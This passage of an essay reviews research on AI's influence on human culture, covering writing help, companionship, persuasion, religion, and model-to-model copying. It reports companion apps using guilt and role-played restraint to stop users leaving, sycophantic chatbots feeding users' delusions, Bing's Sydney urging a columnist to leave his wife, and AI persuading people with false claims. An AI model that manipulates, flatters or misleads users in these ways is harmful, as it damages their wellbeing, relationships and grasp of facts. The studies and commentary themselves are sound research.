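People who can edit what an AI writes for them may not change much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI wrote a paragraph expressing each view. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinions, but they edited only 23% of them, mostly in small ways. For some paragraphs, the AI had only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to make up all the reasons. People left more than 70% of those untouched too. They seem to have accepted reasons they had not thought of, as long as they agreed with the conclusion, so the lack of editing may not mean that the AI had understood them.

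Judgements that have nothing to do with politics can shift too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and working with the AI increased their own bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, character descriptions from a GPT model strengthened or reversed people's gender stereotypes, depending on whether the researchers had set the model up to reinforce or challenge them. The effect of machine influence depends on what the developer or the training data has put in, so these experiments give no reason to think that it is inherently bad for people.

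Few companies would set an autocomplete to support the death penalty, so the default behavior of ordinary assistants matters more. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, which *Technohybridism* cites, AI suggestions drew Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Some writers may want that, for example when applying to a foreign employer. Someone describing her own family's festival is less likely to want it, and she may not notice the change.

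### Fewer ways of saying things

When many people take suggestions from the same few models, their work can also become more alike. *Technohybridism* collects several experiments that found this. Padmakumar and He reported that writing with a chatbot-style model reduced the variety of content across writers. In a study by Barrett Anderson and colleagues, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from other users' ideas. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with access to AI ideas were rated more creative individually but were more similar to each other.

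Their result is the most awkward of these, because each writer has a good reason to accept the help. An invented example shows how quickly the similarity can build up. Suppose there are ten equally popular ways to open a condolence note. Two notes picked at random will then open in the same way 10% of the time. If half the writers switch to a chatbot's favourite opening, which was one of the ten, it will account for 55% of the notes and each of the others for 5%. The chance that two notes match is now:

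0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325

So the chance of a match has more than tripled, although half the writers have changed nothing. Each new note may be better than what its writer would have written alone, but the mourner reads all of them and keeps finding the same sentence.

A culture that has lost variety also has fewer alternatives to fall back on if the popular version turns out to be bad. *Technohybridism* similarly argues that a community needs people with different perspectives to find mistakes in its beliefs. A community could lose those perspectives even if everything the chatbot wrote was accurate.

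The evidence that AI makes language and thinking more uniform comes mostly from single sessions and limited samples. It is less clear outside the laboratory. Juzek cites a study of English news that found more LLM-style vocabulary but no clear sign that the news had become more uniform. Developers could reduce the effect. Training on human feedback tends to make a model's answers less varied, and *Technohybridism* suggests that training methods that preserve variety and a wider choice of models would help. Some convergence is harmless, as when everyone learns to wash their hands.

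### Ideas that outlast the machine

Go players kept some of AlphaGo's ideas because the ideas won games. Similarly, after seeing only a few examples, chess grandmasters applied concepts that researchers had extracted from an AI system. However, Brinkmann and colleagues note that some changes in how people open a game of Go look less alien when compared with the game's earlier history. They also give AlphaFold, a program that works out the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, as a contrasting case. Biologists use its answers but have not gained new intuitions from it, so for now it remains a tool.

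From such cases they derive three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people. It must be hard enough that people rarely find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and teach, and visibly better than what they already do. Their network experiment met all three conditions. In five minutes of practice, the human players got through six networks and the machines through 1,000, which is how the machines found the strategy of accepting early losses. The people who later copied the strategy also understood it, at least in part: in every generation of the mixed populations after the first, about 30% to 50% of the players could describe it. By the last generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine.

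In a simulation with different levels of difficulty, the machines made a lasting difference only if the best strategy was hard for people to discover but could still be taught. If it was easy to discover, people found it without the machines, and if it was too hard to teach, it died out.

"Delve" meets only one of these conditions. It's easy to pass on, but anybody could have found it in a dictionary, and using it wins no points. The three conditions therefore explain how a machine's solution to a problem can last, but they don't cover a machine's tastes, which people may pick up just from seeing them often. Values probably spread more like words than like winning strategies, because they aren't scored. That makes the language studies more relevant to Harari's claim than the Go evidence, although they deal with much smaller things. Without scores, machine-made tastes may also be less stable.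 Most of the mixed populations kept the winning strategy to the end, whereas "delve" went from fashionable to embarrassing in about two years.

All of this is good evidence that machines influence how people speak and what they say they believe, and fairly good evidence that AI assistance makes people's work more alike. It would take much more than this to create a culture that no longer serves people. Someone whose opinion on letting felons vote shifts by half a point has moved towards a view that many people already hold after careful thought, and may be right to do so. Such shifts would become the kind of problem Harari fears if they lasted and added up in one direction, and if people would reject that direction once they understood it. The experiments have not tested any of these conditions. *Technohybridism* ranks the evidence by depth, from single words through stock phrases and ways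 of framing an argument to the concepts people reason with. It finds plenty of evidence at the level of words, but none yet that machines have changed a community's concepts, such as what its members count as cruelty.

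## How AI enters feelings, relationships and belief

People learn what counts as cruelty mostly by talking with other people. For example, a boy might tell his grandmother how he got back at a friend, expecting her to laugh. Instead she goes quiet, then asks whether the friend has spoken to him since. Parents, friends, teachers and clergy pass on many of their values this way, often while talking about something else.

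The grandmother also has something to lose, because if the boy grows up unable to keep a friend, she will have to live with the result. Someone who gives a friend bad advice about a marriage may have to take the friend in for a month. Facing such consequences doesn't make people wise, and loving families have passed down a good deal of cruelty. But the adviser's own life depends a little on how the advice turns out. This is a small example, within one conversation, of the dependence on human hosts that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A chatbot can give the same advice to a million people and not be affected by the results. The company behind it does have something at stake, but often that is whether the customer comes back.

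### Why people confide in machines

AI is cheap, always available, and able to supply the affection, patience and understanding that, as Kulveit and colleagues note, most people can't get without limit from others. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) adds that users needn't worry about annoying an AI.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship depend on which uses are counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of American adults use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship, based on a February 2026 survey. Another Pew chart from that survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, puts the shares among adults under 30 at 20% and 7%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure of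 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who has used a chatbot for amusement.

In the Elon poll, 31% of respondents considered their AI a friend, and 39% agreed that it understood them better than most people do. But 59% would rather talk with friends and family, and only 11% preferred AI. Some are drawn to AI as a listener because it has nothing at stake. One respondent described it as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". A sister who heard the same thing would be frightened and might drive over, a reaction the respondent wanted to avoid but which could save a life.

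### Loneliness, attachment and time with other people

Several trials have tested whether chatbots make people less lonely. In one, researchers at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at about 9%. Texting a fellow student had an advantage over the chatbot, because the two students could become friends in person.

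Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), looked for both harm and benefit. For three weeks, people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. It would therefore be wrong to assume that AI companions are addictive by nature.

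A chatbot's friendliness may matter more than whether people use one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the year before the study.

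In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But participants' sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking". They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

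Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of short exchanges, and these ratings would overstate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot after a month. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that scores for relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They didn't show that the training caused the rise, but one would expect a rise if companies selected chatbots for their immediate appeal. The moderately warm versions were the most popular in the trial, so this pressure may increase warmth only up to a point.

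Flattery from an AI seems to affect what people expect of their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Some had a sycophantic AI, which agreed with them and supported their views, and others had a neutral or challenging one. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take their problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent as much time with other people as before.

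A fifth of a point is a small change, and the comparison measures only the effect of adding flattery to an AI, so it doesn't show whether neutral AI is harmless. The change happened because participants with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the narrower this gap was, the less satisfied they were with those people. In a separate experiment, one conversation with a sycophantic AI led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. How much effort friends should have to make with each other is a value, though a modest one, and this experiment is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that AI changed one.

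When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave objective advice. Tom Davidson's hope that people will refuse culture that is bad for them looks weaker here, because the harm is slight and appears weeks after the pleasure, although 45% of the participants did not choose the sycophantic AI.

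The longest study followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak, at about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplying them gives the size of the whole route from chatbot to well-being:

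0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02

So a large difference in chatbot use was associated with a barely visible difference in well-being by this route. Zhang and colleagues also measured the time users spent with other people only in the second survey, so their data would look the same whether a user turned to a chatbot after losing touch with her friends or lost touch with them because of the chatbot.

They add that even when someone is content to spend her evenings with a chatbot, her friends lose the conversations they would have had with her. An AI companion could therefore weaken a circle of friends in which only one person uses it, although nobody has measured this yet.

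Some of the evidence is positive. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard. In the Elon poll, 77% of the users often or sometimes felt better after talking with AI, and one user isolated by illness relied on it for social contact. The AI probably helps her, and it's hard to see what value it has displaced in her case. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships.

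AI companionship doesn't always serve the user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye. The tactics, which included guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint, kept people in the conversation longer. If a user comes to believe that logging off is unkind, that moral belief benefits the company.

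### Persuasion and shared facts

People who live together also need to agree on some facts, and they reach much of that agreement by arguing with each other. AI is now very good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models against human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released that June. Participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

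The researchers gave the humans a serious chance. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

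| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two studies) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with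 how far opinions moved.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. This is worrying for shared reality because when a chatbot tells someone something false in private, nobody else hears it and can object, as an opponent or a heckler could in a public debate.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The donations were for children who had no part in the conversation, so AI persuasion can benefit people other than those who use it or talk to it.

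Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

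A single conversation with a very persuasive machine therefore has only a small lasting effect. But parents and friends also shape people's values over many conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of hundreds of chats add up or fade as quickly as they appear. The participants were also paid to sit through the argument with a stranger. In ordinary life they might have closed the window or asked a friend's opinion.

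The same ability can remove false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, who found that talking with AI improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. However, in a 2026 study, Costello and other colleagues showed that AI can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. Whether AI weakens or strengthens such beliefs depends largely on the instructions it is given. People benefit when a chatbot helps them give up a false belief, but a campaign's chatbot that misleads voters serves the campaign instead.

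Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones. It could also give power to the companies that own the models, which can decide what the models will argue for even if every campaign can use them. Giving those companies such power would be a step towards the rule by a few that Davidson warns about.

### Scripture and religious advice

People already bring religious questions to AI, which fits Harari's forecast about religions founded on books, but nobody has good figures on how many do. About a quarter of the users in the Elon poll had used AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, a category that could include both a prayer and an essay on Plato.

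The clearest cases of AI interpreting scripture come from Islam. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes chatbots that answer from the Quran alone, from the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) or from religious law. It uses the term "algorithmic religious authority" for the legitimacy people grant to a system that gives religious guidance. These chatbots widen access to religious knowledge but may weaken the *ulama*, the trained scholars who have traditionally interpreted it. Search engines started this shift, and Muslims were joking about "Sheikh Google" before chatbots arrived.

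*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which reviews early studies, notes that AI appeals most where religious authorities are distant, disputed or unavailable. A convert in a town with no mosque, for example, might want to know before dawn in Ramadan whether her medicine breaks the fast. A chatbot's answer may serve her very well, but a scholar would probably ask how ill she was, and would have to defend his ruling to the next scholar she met. If she and thousands of others stop asking scholars, the practice could change without anyone arguing for the change.

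So far, scholars describe this only as a possibility, and none of these works measures a change in what religious people believe or do. It also supports only part of Harari's argument, because a chatbot can recite the text, but believers still have to decide that its reading binds them.

Ordinary chatbots may be affecting religion in a way that Harari doesn't predict, by leaving it out of their advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested models on everyday ethical questions that touch on religion. The models mentioned religion fairly readily when a question was abstract, such as the meaning of existence, but often omitted it from practical advice on personal problems, even where human raters thought it relevant. Someone who asks about guilt over a dying parent might get suggestions about therapy and journaling but not confession. The paper suggests that training data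 or developers' choices may explain the differences between models, but doesn't claim that anyone intended them. The omission matters little to secular users, but believers get advice that doesn't account for their faith, and they may not notice.

Developers can change this kind of behaviour. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested 14 models on 120 Christian scenarios, with and without structured instructions. The instructions raised the models' scores by 10.8 points for recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services. When a chatbot refers someone to another person, the advice comes from somebody with a stake in the outcome. Chao says the test is a measuring tool and doesn't endorse AI as a pastoral authority.

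In all of these cases, people brought an existing faith to the machine. Crustafarianism differs because its members were AI agents, which produced the religion on a network of their own.

### Delusional spirals

People have also formed new beliefs about God and about chatbots themselves after talking to chatbots. From 2025, journalists reported on users whose long conversations drew them into what the press called "AI psychosis" or "delusional spirals". *DelusionEval* (2026) lists common elements of these cases, including conspiracy theories, romance with the chatbot, claims that it had become conscious and a conviction that the conversations had divine significance.

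*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) goes beyond press reports by examining the conversations of people harmed by such spirals. The chatbots encouraged users' grandiose beliefs about themselves and used affectionate, intimate language. The conversations also contained mistaken claims about AI sentience, and those that included talk of a relationship tended to be extremely long. One participant died by suicide. Others were delusional for weeks, which seriously damaged their careers and relationships.

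The logs are good evidence of what happened in these conversations but not of how often it happens, because the researchers selected people who had already come to harm. Some of them may already have been ill or about to become ill. In the Elon poll, 15% of users said their AI at times made them feel less in touch with reality, but that feeling can fall far short of a delusion, so the figure doesn't measure how many users had delusions. *DelusionEval* tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 affected users and found that they still respond in ways typical of a spiral. The test can't show how many users would come to believe those responses.

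A delusion that only one person holds isn't yet culture. In these unusual cases, people who had apparently never met arrived at much the same beliefs because similar machines had encouraged them. A user who loses his job over a spiral may stop talking about his revelation, but the model that contributed to the spiral can start the same conversation with someone else. This corresponds to the fasting regime in the toy model, with a machine copying the belief.

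It's hard to say whose interests these beliefs serve. The users suffer, and nobody has shown that the chatbot has interests. The company may gain some hours of use, but a lawsuit could outweigh that gain. Families have already sued over the deaths of young chatbot users, as Kirk and colleagues note, and American states have demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

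## How machine copying changes which ideas survive

In the toy model, the fasting regime was equally catchy whether a person or a machine recommended it. That is probably wrong, because people and machines change what they pass on in different ways. If a machine's small changes are all in the same direction, they can determine which version of an idea survives, even when nobody falls ill and nobody tries to persuade anyone.

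### What machines select for

Machines now handle ideas at several points as they pass from one person to another. A recommender system ranks a news article, a chatbot summarises it, a writing assistant rephrases a reader's comment on it, and a developer may later train a new model on all three texts. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* therefore calls AI both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture.

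Each of these steps gives some variants an advantage. Ranking favours posts that do well on something a system can count, such as clicks. Summarising favours points that still make sense in one sentence, and rephrasing favours wording the model was likely to produce anyway. Training favours whatever appears most often. A family's bread recipe might say to knead the dough until it feels like an earlobe. A chatbot asked for a short version may well write "knead for ten minutes", which is clear and matches most other recipes. A cook who learns from the summary will make decent bread, but she won't learn the earlobe test, which works even when the kitchen is cold.

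Human minds filter culture too. Guilbeault and colleagues review experiments in which a rare variant beat a common one because it suited people's minds better, and others in which weak biases drew large groups towards the same categories. Many proverbs rhyme, presumably because rhyme helps people remember them. A machine can reproduce an unrhymed proverb just as easily, so some features that once helped ideas survive may stop mattering.

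### Why a chain of learners forgets where it began

A theorem about iterated learning describes the effects such leanings can have over time. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) imagined a line of learners. Each hears some sentences from the previous learner, infers which language probably produced them, and speaks that language to the next. Every learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. They need more evidence to adopt a language with a low prior. The learner combines the prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule to get new probabilities, called the posterior, and then samples from the posterior, which means picking a language at random according to those probabilities.

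Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough learners, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever language the chain began with. The main step is short. Write P(h) for the prior probability of language h, and P(d) for the overall probability of hearing the sentences d. Suppose one generation already speaks each language with its prior probability. The chance that the next learner adopts h is then:

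sum over all d of P(h given d) × P(d) = sum over all d of P(d given h) × P(h) = P(h)

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It will get there from any starting point as long as each language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't just cycle between them.

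What the first learner heard enters the chain once, while the prior has an effect at every step. Longer lessons slow the process but don't change where it ends. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the chain started with, people ended up with a straight line sloping upwards within one to four generations. Researchers have applied the same framework to colour terms and to how people sort objects into categories, according to the online tutorial *Model 16*.

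The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. All the learners must have the same prior and know how speakers turn a language into sentences. Each must learn from a single predecessor or from a random member of a large population. Learning from several teachers can produce a different result, as can a chain in which some languages benefit their speakers and therefore spread. Learners must also sample languages in proportion to how probable they consider them. If they always adopt the most probable language instead, the chain can exaggerate a weak preference. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, a prior only slightly above 50% led to the same result as a much stronger one.

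*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain of learners can also keep its original language forever if each learner gets a slightly longer lesson than the one before. Libraries may also help a starting culture survive, since a reader who opens a 200-year-old book skips the chain. The theorem therefore fits habits and retold stories better than scripture or law, where people can check the original.

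### A story about a flood

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when people and machines both copy ideas. Two versions of a story circulate in a town whose river once flooded. In version A, the council had skipped repairs to the flood wall. In version B, neighbours rescued one another in rowing boats. Both are true, but each retelling passes on only one.

People retelling the story change A to B with probability 0.1 and B to A with probability 0.3, perhaps because they enjoy blaming the council. The mix stops changing when as many tellings switch one way as the other. If A is the share of tellings that use version A, this happens when 0.1 × A = 0.3 × (1 − A), so A settles at 75%. Machines in this example change A to B with probability 0.3 and B to A with probability 0.1. If only machines retold the story, A would settle at 25%.

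Now let machines do a share *m* of the copying:

A turns into B with probability 0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.3*m* = 0.1 + 0.2*m*

B turns into A with probability 0.3(1 − *m*) + 0.1*m* = 0.3 − 0.2*m*

share of A in the long run = (0.3 − 0.2*m*) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 − 0.5*m*

The two probabilities always add up to 0.4, so each copying leaves 0.6 of the remaining distance to the long-run level. If the town starts with A at 75%, the share changes like this:

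| Copyings | No machines | Machines do half | Machines do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 36% |
| 5 | 75% | 52% | 29% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

No machine has invented anything or hidden version A, and everything in version B is true. But if the townspeople remember only the rowing boats, they may never repair the wall.

The machines' influence also depends on how often they change the story. Suppose they have the same bias but make changes only a tenth as often, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. If they did half the copying, A would settle at about 70% instead of 50%, because people would be making most of the changes. Machines that copy almost word for word therefore have little influence on which version wins as long as people still do much of the copying. If such machines did 90% of it, A would settle at about 51%, and if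 they did all of it, A would still fall to 25%, but more slowly. How much real models alter what they pass on, and in which direction, therefore matters a lot.

### Telephone games with language models

Researchers can measure this by having a model play the telephone game with copies of itself. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) began with 20 human-written texts, chosen to vary widely in toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They told a model to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 generations. They tested six models and ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, which made 1,800 chains.

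To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicted the final value of each property from its initial value:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, the value approaches *I* ÷ (1 − *s*) as the chain continues. Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − *s*. They calculated attractors this way partly to avoid assuming that LLMs have priors in the sense that people do. In the flood example, one retelling by people gives *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6, so the attractor is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%.

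Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity stayed about as varied as it was at the start when models only rephrased texts, but settled at a higher level when they had more freedom. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, which fits the point about faithful copying.

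A single answer can give the wrong idea of where a chain will end up. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one generation, but after nine generations the Llama model's text had become much less toxic. Developers who test one answer at a time could miss this.

The models in that study are now old. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer one, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each chain 100 times, with these average results:

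| What they tracked | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a news story about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
| Assertiveness of ten texts about sweeteners (0–10) | 2.4 to 7.2 | about 4.4 |
| Viewpoints in a text about data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy texts that acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Anxious posts that were still mainly anxious | 100% | 96% |
| Angry posts that were still mainly angry | 100% | 94% |
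| Disgusted posts that were still mainly disgusted | 100% | 4% |

Most of the lost details in the library story were gone within 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges usually disappeared within the first few steps. A councillor's warning that costs were "likely to increase" might therefore be restated without the hedge or dropped entirely.

The privacy text presented its three viewpoints as beliefs held by different people. As the text passed along the chains, these viewpoints tended to become frameworks with pillars and numbered lists, though the advocacy for any side didn't get much stronger. Someone could read the final version and learn the key principles of data privacy without learning that people disagree about them.

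The posts about emotions all described someone leaving a job for a new one in Seattle. The disgusted version morally condemned the old workplace, but by the end of the chain 61% of its copies mainly expressed hope. Anger and anxiety lasted through the chain. But after a single step in which Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to share the text with a human reader, only 59% of the angry posts were still mainly angry and only 27% of the anxious ones were still mainly anxious. Most of the rest had become hopeful.

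People use anger and disgust to tell each other that something is wrong. If a tenant's furious letter about mould reaches the landlord as a hopeful note about improving the building, the landlord may reasonably conclude that the mould can wait. This change in tone is the clearest sign in these experiments that machine copying can work against human concerns, although the result comes from one model and another LLM judged it.

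Other results were more reassuring, because the machine selected arguments roughly as people would. When four arguments about a policy competed for space in one text, those that people tend to find persuasive kept about 25% of their content, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. The chains also showed almost no preference for either side of the policy debates.

Ghafouri and Ferrara cite older research in which people's retellings lost detail, tended to sound more certain each time, and favored emotional content. Their machine chains also lost detail, but they made overconfident texts less certain and hesitant ones more certain, and they dampened emotion. Some of these changes might benefit a culture. However, people who read texts from the end of the chains remembered fewer facts, yet rated the texts as more credible and polished than the originals, so a reader would have little reason to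 suspect that anything was missing.

Telling a model to share "the important parts" also invites it to cut, and a real assistant can often look up the original. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites studies that found similar convergence in repeated translation, paraphrasing and code rewriting, but also studies of loops that keep exploring instead of settling. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with LLM chains had not tested how well task knowledge survives when the experimenters know the correct rules. Those chains are therefore better evidence about tone and emphasis than about practical know-how.

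People may not need to do much of the copying to make a difference, if they take part at the right point. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They collected 427 stories with the help of 333 people. Human judges found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were more alike.

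When a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied, and the extra variety lasted to the end. When people did the revising, they also added variety, but the stories scored lower for creativity. In the flood example, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of a starting difference would survive five copyings. The AI stages in this experiment seem to have preserved more of the human plan than that, probably because the AI tended to keep and elaborate what it received, whereas people more often cut or changed it. But the experiment had only six stages, and a plan that survives five rounds of AI editing might not survive a hundred.

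### How Sydney outlived Bing Chat

All of these chains used models that had finished training. A variant can last much longer if it gets into the text that developers use to train new models. Sydney is the best-known example.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes took on a moody, needy character called Sydney, which was its internal code name. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes one reply that included "I am Sydney, but I am not" and then repeated "I am, but I am not" until it ran out of room. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published a long conversation in which Sydney declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversation length, and the character mostly disappeared from Bing.

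By then Sydney was all over the web, in news reports, screenshots and forum posts. Developers train models on web text, and later models could imitate Sydney. In 2024, Roose reported that chatbots from other companies had described him with suspicion or hostility, and he suspected that they had learned this from the coverage.

This route is plausible, but much of it is inference. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular article was used to train a particular model. If a model can play Sydney on request, that shows only that it has learned about the character, as it might have learned about Dracula. The hostility towards Roose appeared without anyone asking for Sydney, so it would be better evidence of transmission if it did come from the coverage.

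People did most of the selecting here, whereas Harari worries about machines choosing what survives. Bing also gave many dull answers about films and flights, but the articles were about its strange ones. People most often copied the replies that Microsoft least wanted, so those had the best chance of reaching the next generation of models.

### When models learn from models

Sydney reached the web largely because people wrote about it. Models can also learn from text that other models wrote, but they get worse if they learn from little else, which researchers call model collapse. They lose rare words and ideas first, and then their output becomes narrower and more repetitive.

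Chance alone can begin to eliminate rare expressions. Suppose a regional expression appears in one text in 1,000, and each new model learns only from 1,000 texts by the previous model. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model has no other way of learning it, the expression is lost permanently. A phrase that appears in one text in ten is almost certain to survive. So copying mainly removes what was already rare, including the speech of small communities.

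Guo and colleagues treat model collapse as a case of iterated learning. They ran two 7-billion-parameter models through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. One of their measures was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Copying seems to have made the language more regular at first, then begun to destroy the structure that carried meaning.

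In two other versions of the experiment, Guo and colleagues kept only 70% of the passages each time. The structure didn't last when they picked the passages at random, but it did when they kept those that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the content, such as by answering questions about it. Similarly, in experiments with people, invented languages degenerate if they only have to be easy to learn, but keep a useful structure if people also have to communicate with them. This supports the idea from *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has served people partly because it had to work for them. But the reader in Guo and colleagues' experiment was another language model, so a machine can apply at least some of the pressure to stay understandable.

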